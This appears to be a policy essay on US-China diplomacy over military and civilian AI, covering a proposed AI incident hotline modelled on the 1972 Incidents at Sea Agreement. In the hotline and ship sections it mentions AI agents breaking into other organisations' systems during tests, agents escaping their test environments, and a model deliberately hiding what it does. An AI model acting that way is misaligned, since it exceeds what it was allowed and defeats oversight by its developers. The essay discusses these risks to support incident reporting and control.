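In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. Neither government gave up anything it was known to want, and neither can check what software the other's generals use for advice, but the statement gives officials on both sides a rule to cite.

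Wider efforts have lost support from the most important countries. The Netherlands and South Korea began a series of summits on military AI in 2023. At the first, in The Hague, the United States and China endorsed a general call for responsible use. China declined to endorse a more detailed document in Seoul the next year. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a list of principles, but the United States and China did not.

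The UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 in December 2024 for more talks on autonomous weapons. The United States voted in favour, but a year later it joined Russia in opposing a similar resolution. These resolutions aren't binding. The UN also created a scientific panel on AI in 2025, but limited it to civilian uses.

The United States and China resumed talks on AI in September 2026. China's commerce ministry called a session held during trade negotiations the "first dialogue" on AI, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials from the two countries had already discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, so the session was the first only under the trade mechanism. During Xi's state visit later that month, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House promised the next exchange "by November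 2026", while Beijing said it would be "in November 2026", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that they had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Such an agreement would cover far more than the 2024 statement, but VOA notes that neither government put it in writing after the talks. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi says that AI must always remain under human control and doesn't mention weapons.

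Neither side has explained what counts as involvement. The Czech site Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or would have to confirm each strike. Even the stricter rule would not have prevented the near-boarding of the Chinese ship in the spring, because an analyst, his superiors and the officers planning the interception were all involved and had all believed a false report.

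The Taiwanese news site UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the separate dialogue between officials would take place on 27 November. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng had led the previous round. Three days before the planned session, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. By early December, no public report had clearly confirmed that the session took place. The White House could perhaps count the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen as the promised exchange, but a meeting at that level doesn't settle technical details.

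The United States and China kept competing around the time of these talks. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, and Beijing objected. Bessent still described American leadership in AI as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, thinks Trump is freer to approve talks because he is confident in the American lead. But Chan told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

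### A hotline, and who answers it

An incident channel requires much less of the two countries than a slowdown does. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese power company during a test, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Chinese officials would have to decide quickly whether they were under attack. A credible call from Washington could help them.

The government making the call has to know what happened. Paul Triolo told VOA that each country would first need to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other, and employ technical staff to handle the reports. In October, the United States was still only considering mandatory reporting. Chan would focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.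 Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, thinks both presidents should be told quickly about an incident affecting nuclear command systems.

The channel also raises questions of trust. A government that reports an escaped AI agent reveals something about what its companies are building, and a government that attacked deliberately could use the channel to claim the attack was an accident. The other side might also not answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart.

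### Rules for ships that meet at sea

The US and Soviet navies solved a similar problem in 1972. Their ships and aircraft followed each other constantly, and crews on both sides pointed guns, flew low over decks and steered across each other's paths. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan, and any such accident might have led to shooting.

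John Warner, the US Secretary of the Navy, and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, commander of the Soviet Navy, signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972. It required ships to keep clear of each other's formations and use agreed signals to show what they were about to do. It banned mock attacks and shining searchlights at a ship's bridge. Each navy had to warn of dangerous exercises, usually three to five days ahead, and report incidents through its naval attachés. Officers from both navies met every year to review what had gone wrong.

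The number of serious incidents fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 by the mid-1970s. Better political relations may explain part of the fall, but the two navies kept meeting after relations worsened in the 1980s. The agreement's modest scope helped. It set no limit on the number of ships and required neither navy to reveal secret designs. The officers who ran it were sailors, so they could judge each other's explanations, and they kept most complaints out of the newspapers.

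American and Chinese officers have a weaker version of this arrangement. They met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026 to discuss safety at sea and in the air and to review how well both sides had followed their rules for encounters, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting* (2026). The rules date from 2014 and are voluntary. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the two governments had also agreed in September to speed up work on military crisis communications.

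The comparison with ships has limits. A captain can see the other ship and its flag, but the victim of an AI agent may not know who built it, and the agent's owner may not know that it has left its test environment. The 1972 agreement also dealt only with contact between rival forces and did nothing to slow the building of either fleet.

A similar AI agreement could ban tests that might reach the other country's power grids, hospitals or nuclear command systems, and require a warning when an agent escapes. Technical staff could meet every year to review records of past incidents. Both governments could do this without revealing how capable their best models are. But the agreement would do little about a model that deliberately hid what it was doing, because its developer would not know there was anything to report.
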